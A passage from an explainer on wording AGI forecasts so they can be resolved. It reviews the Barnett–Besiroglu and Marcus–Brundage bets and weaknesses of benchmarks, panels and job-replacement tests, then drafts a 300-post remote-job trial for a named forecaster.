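Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 1 January 2026, and Tomás B. accepted, with $500 on each side. For 1 January 2030 they offered three to one in their own favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the first deadline. Barnett had not yet lost under the rules but expected to, and didn't want to win on a technicality. The mathematics and benchmark conditions have since been met. The two that depend on the physical world, the dishwashing robot and the Tesla cars, had still not been met in 2025.

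Barnett's review explains why the conditions were so weak. Barnett found that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only a standard method. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, so it reflected how little anyone had tried rather than how hard the problems were. Incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS, and 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. Barnett still thought the dishwashing condition was sound.

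Readers still argued over terms that were worded exactly. They discussed whether GPT-4's average of 86.4% on MMLU implied 80% on each of its 57 tasks, which it doesn't. One reader was willing to take the 2030 bet too, but wanted it cancelled if the leading companies deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and that reader wasn't sure.

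The bet was also a poor measure of beliefs about AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to expect a profit from the 2030 bet, and Barnett expected to lose it. Several people pointed out that someone who expects a catastrophe has little use for money afterwards. One remedy is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay at once and collect a larger sum later if the world is still normal.

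Both sides agreed that the events fell well short of AGI. After conceding, Barnett gave a median date of 2025 for AI that does very well on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life. The second date had been about 2070, so the progress did count as evidence, but his medians still put 22 years between passing the tests and the event people cared about.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

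On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet much closer to AGI itself. Gary Marcus is the critic of AI companies who appeared earlier, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
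2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays that could win an Oscar;
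9. make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize;
10. turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it doesn't. At those odds Brundage should be at least 91% confident. But both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at risk. Soon after they made the bet, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

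The terms address several problems that Barnett and Besiroglu encountered. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring to each task is fine. A task counts as feasible if AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This means nobody has to run the test, but the judges then have to guess the result. Both sides must accept the judges, who have wide discretion and may take months to decide.

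Marcus and Brundage have already had to amend the wording. They added that the obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original demand for "arbitrary" proofs, because a proof may cite results that nobody has yet put into a computer's library. The test now uses 20 papers from different fields, and the system must succeed on all of them. The papers may rely only on results that are in such a library or can be proved from it in a few pages. No one has defined "bug-free", and testing can't show that a long program has no bugs.

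The bet is still open. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes the last task look achievable, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for the fourth. But Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI has to complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it completes all the others.

This makes the threshold oddly high. By Marcus and Brundage's count, ordinary adults could be expected to do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If a system were as good as an expert at everything, it would score six and Brundage would lose. One reader of the bet objected that the seventh, eighth and ninth tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Marcus could therefore win at the end of 2027 even if Ana's milestone had already been reached. A win for Brundage would be much better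 evidence than a high benchmark score, and he and Marcus call it strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. It still wouldn't be sufficient for Ana, because none of the ten tasks involves holding a job.

### A prediction with no conditions

All of these attempts are better than the bare "AGI 2027" in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The other eight predictions on that page each describe an event. One is that an agent will work for customers for a month and then fail only half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without a change to its underlying model. Another is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. Someone would still have to choose the agent, the tasks and the human team, but people with different theories of intelligence could agree on the result.

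People may disagree about whether "AGI 2027" came true, judging by how the report graded an earlier prediction. In 2025 it predicted that agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Three groups reported discoveries, and the report graded the prediction a partial hit because people didn't broadly agree on how significant the discoveries were. "AGI" is a vaguer term than "meaningful discovery", and more money and reputation depend on it.

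### Fixed exams, fresh tasks, jobs and panels

Using new problems partly addresses the risk of training towards the test. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof. In July, the Ramanujan Machine (2026) project released a list of formulas for a contest. Some had known proofs, which the project kept encrypted during the contest, and others had never been proved, so entrants could not rely on every problem having a known solution. Experts take a long time to write new problems, so such sets are small and their scores are imprecise. Six right out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

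| Kind of test | Example | How a system short of AGI could pass | How an AGI could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of tasks | MMLU | Training on similar tasks | Errors in the answer key |
| Fresh or hidden tasks | First Proof | All the tasks are from its best field | Tasks that defeat most experts too |
| Paid work judged by clients | Remote Labor Index | Clear briefs with all the files attached | Judges who share one client's taste |
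| Replacement of staff | Automated Coder | A company accepts worse work to save money | Laws or customers require a person |
| Expert panel | LEAP | A few impressive demonstrations | Experts who raise their standard |

From the top of the table down to staff replacement, the tests get closer to what Ana means by AGI, but also slower, more expensive and more dependent on things other than AI. Layoffs are a particularly poor signal. A company may lay off staff because sales are falling, and a law requiring a human signature may lead a hospital to keep staff whom an AI could replace.

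Expert panels, unlike fixed rules, can consider every kind of evidence, but their verdict depends on who the members are. The Manifold market on weak AGI was meant to follow the majority of "industry experts", which a commenter compared to asking a car salesman how good the car is. LEAP's mixture of backgrounds reduces that problem, though its members could still agree that AGI exists while meaning different things by "AGI". A panel works better if it judges particular pieces of work than if it votes on whether AGI exists.

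### A resolution text for Ana's forecast

Much smaller forecasts are good models for wording such a test. *AI and Its Consequences* includes one about whether AI can detect breaches of chess's touch-move rule, which requires a player who touches a piece to move it. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in over 90% of ambiguous cases, with a careful, knowledgeable person as the standard of comparison.

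Ana can do the same for her claim that, by the end of 2028, one AI system will be able to do any remote desk job as well as an experienced employee. Below, a "post" means one job at one employer.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | One named system, with the same weights and tools in every post. It may keep notes and run several copies. Its developer may not retrain or adapt it after the organiser draws the posts. |
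| Tasks | The organiser draws 60 occupations at random from an official list of those that people can do remotely, then five employers for each. The system holds each of the 300 posts for a year. |
| Comparison group | At each employer, a person with at least three years' experience in the occupation does an equivalent job. That person may use any software on sale in December 2026. |
| Reliability | The system passes an occupation if its work meets the standard for an experienced employee in at least four of the five posts. It must pass at least 57 occupations. Forged results or unauthorised access count as failure in that post. |
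| Cost | In each post, the system and any people who check its work cost no more than the employee. |
| Human help | Colleagues may give instructions, answers and feedback, for no more hours than they give the employee. |
| Judge | Three experienced people in each occupation, with no stake in an AI company, review records of the work without knowing who did it. The majority decides. |
| Deadline | The developer hands over the finished system by 31 December 2028. The trial starts by 30 June 2029. If nobody organises it by then, the forecast is void. |

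Requiring the system to pass 57 of the 60 occupations, rather than all of them, allows for bad luck. Suppose the system does well enough in 95% of posts, with failures spread evenly. It would pass any given occupation about 98% of the time, but all 60 only a quarter of the time. With three failures allowed, it would pass the trial 95% of the time. A system that can do only 90% of all occupations would pass about 6% of the time, and one that can do only 80% would almost never pass.

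So even this trial isn't strictly sufficient for "any remote desk job". If the system couldn't do 1% of the occupations, a random draw of 60 would miss all of those more than half the time. Ana has to either accept "nearly all" in place of "any" or test every occupation on the list.

The trial would be expensive but affordable. Paying 300 employees $60 an hour for 2,000 hours would cost $36 million, and the system may cost as much again. The total of $72 million is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, which Benaich puts at $105 billion by late summer 2026. Finding 300 employers who would let an unproven system do a real job is likely to be harder than paying for the trial.

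Ana's 2,000-hour horizon is still her reason for expecting the system to pass, but it isn't in the text and no longer determines whether she was right. Clara can accept the trial because a random draw will almost certainly include jobs with a lot of teaching or negotiating. Ben may still want a longer trial, since a year isn't enough to show whether a system would keep up with a colleague who has been learning the job for five years.

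Anyone who thinks AGI must also do physical work would reject a pass as proof of AGI. So would anyone who follows Chollet in defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because the developer might have trained the system on millions of examples from every occupation on the official list, and the trial would not reveal it. To meet this second objection, Ana could reserve some of the 60 places for occupations that did not exist when the developer finished training the system, and require the developer to disclose how much practice the system had in the others.
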